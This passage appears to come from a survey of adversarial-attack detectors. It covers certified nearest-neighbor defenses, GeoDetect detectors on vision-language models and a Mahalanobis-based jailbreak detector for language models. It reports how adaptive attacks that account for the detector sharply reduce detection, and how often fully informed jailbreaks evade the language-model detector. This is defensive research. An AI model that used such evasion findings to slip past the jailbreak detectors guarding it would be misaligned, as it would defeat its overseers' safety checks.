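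The same paper includes a version with a mathematical guarantee. It uses a single nearest neighbor and a network built so that a pixel change of size $\delta$ never moves the representation by more than $\delta$. Let $m$ be the distance to the nearest training image of a wrong class minus the distance to the nearest one of the correct class. A change of size $\delta$ can shorten the first distance and lengthen the second by at most $\delta$ each, so the label can't change unless $\delta$ is at least $m/2$. If the nearest correct image is at distance 3 and the nearest wrong one is at distance 5, no pixel change smaller than 1 can change the label.

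On MNIST, using the first layer, Sitawarin and Wagner guaranteed that no change up to 0.5 could alter the label for 80% of test digits, and no change up to 1 could do so for 36%. The system's clean accuracy was about 97%. These changes are small compared with the average of about 1.5 needed to fool ordinary networks, but the guarantees hold against every attacker, including one with full knowledge of the system. At the deepest layer they tried, the guarantee for changes up to 0.5 covered only 27% of digits.

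### Vision-language models

*GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied the earlier measures to models that handle images and text together. One of these models, CLIP, gives an image and a matching caption similar vectors, and it can classify a picture by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a cat". ALBEF and TCL, two other models in the study, also combine the image and text into a joint representation.

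GeoDetect scores an image by LID, Mahalanobis distance, kernel density or the average distance to its ten nearest neighbors in a batch of clean images. This last score, called k-NN, ignores labels, unlike DkNN. The measures changed little from earlier detectors, but they detected oblivious attacks very well. Under an attack with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255 on ImageNet images classified by a CLIP model with a ResNet-50, AUROC was 99.7% for k-NN, 99.3% for LID and 96.6% for Mahalanobis distance.

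On ALBEF, Mahalanobis distance did best against the same kind of attack, at 99.9% compared with 91.9% for LID. But when the attack targeted ALBEF's joint representation, still without taking the detector into account, AUROC on ImageNet fell to 81% for Mahalanobis distance, 79% for LID and 52% for k-NN. No measure was best on every model.

A theorem in the paper states that adversarial vectors are, on average, farther than clean vectors from randomly chosen clean vectors. The proof assumes an attacker who makes the altered vectors as different as possible from the clean distribution, which is a reasonable model of some oblivious attacks. An attacker who wants to evade the detector would instead keep the altered vectors close to the clean distribution, so the theorem does not guarantee any protection against such an attacker.

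The paper tests adaptive attacks, which makes it more informative than most of its predecessors. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues subtracted 0.1 times the detector's score from the objective that the attack maximizes. The attacker and the detector used different batches of clean images, so the attack couldn't rely on the detector's exact neighbors. The table shows AUROC in percent before and after this change for attacks on the image representation. The task was matching images with captions from two photograph collections, Flickr30k and COCO.

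| Model | k-NN, Flickr30k | k-NN, COCO | LID, Flickr30k | LID, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with ResNet-50 | 99.99 → 67.82 | 99.97 → 74.47 | 98.45 → 83.81 | 99.54 → 93.14 |
| CLIP with vision transformer | 100 → 61.16 | 100 → 68.44 | 99.37 → 31.56 | 99.98 → 83.82 |
| ALBEF | 99.75 → 51.38 | 98.54 → 71.53 | 94.99 → 71.78 | 91.80 → 89.86 |
| TCL | 96.10 → 51.27 | 98.01 → 74.19 | 90.88 → 77.15 | 89.32 → 88.70 |

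The k-NN scores contradict Hasanebrahimi and colleagues' conclusion that GeoDetect remains robust. Two of them are close to guessing, and the best is 74%. LID did better, but on Flickr30k with CLIP's vision transformer it ranked the adversarial image as less suspicious than the clean one in more than two thirds of pairs.

The higher LID scores may also overstate the detector's performance. When the attack targeted the joint representation, LID's AUROC rose after the attacker took the detector into account, from 74% to 90% on ALBEF with Flickr30k. Knowing about a detector can't make an attacker worse off, because the original attack is still available. Part of the rise could come from the smaller batches that the detector used in the adaptive test, but the attack may also have been badly tuned, and LID has misled gradient attacks before.

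### Language models

Researchers have also tried using Mahalanobis scores to detect jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a language model break its safety rules. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) represents each prompt by 15 numbers that measure how closely the model's hidden states, at several layers and positions, align with a direction associated with refusing requests. The detector flags a prompt if its 15 numbers are far, in Mahalanobis distance, from those of ordinary harmless and harmful prompts. Fitting it requires no examples of jailbreaks. It reached an AUROC of 0.99 on jailbreaks that were not designed to evade it. When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, the best attack succeeded 7% of the time.
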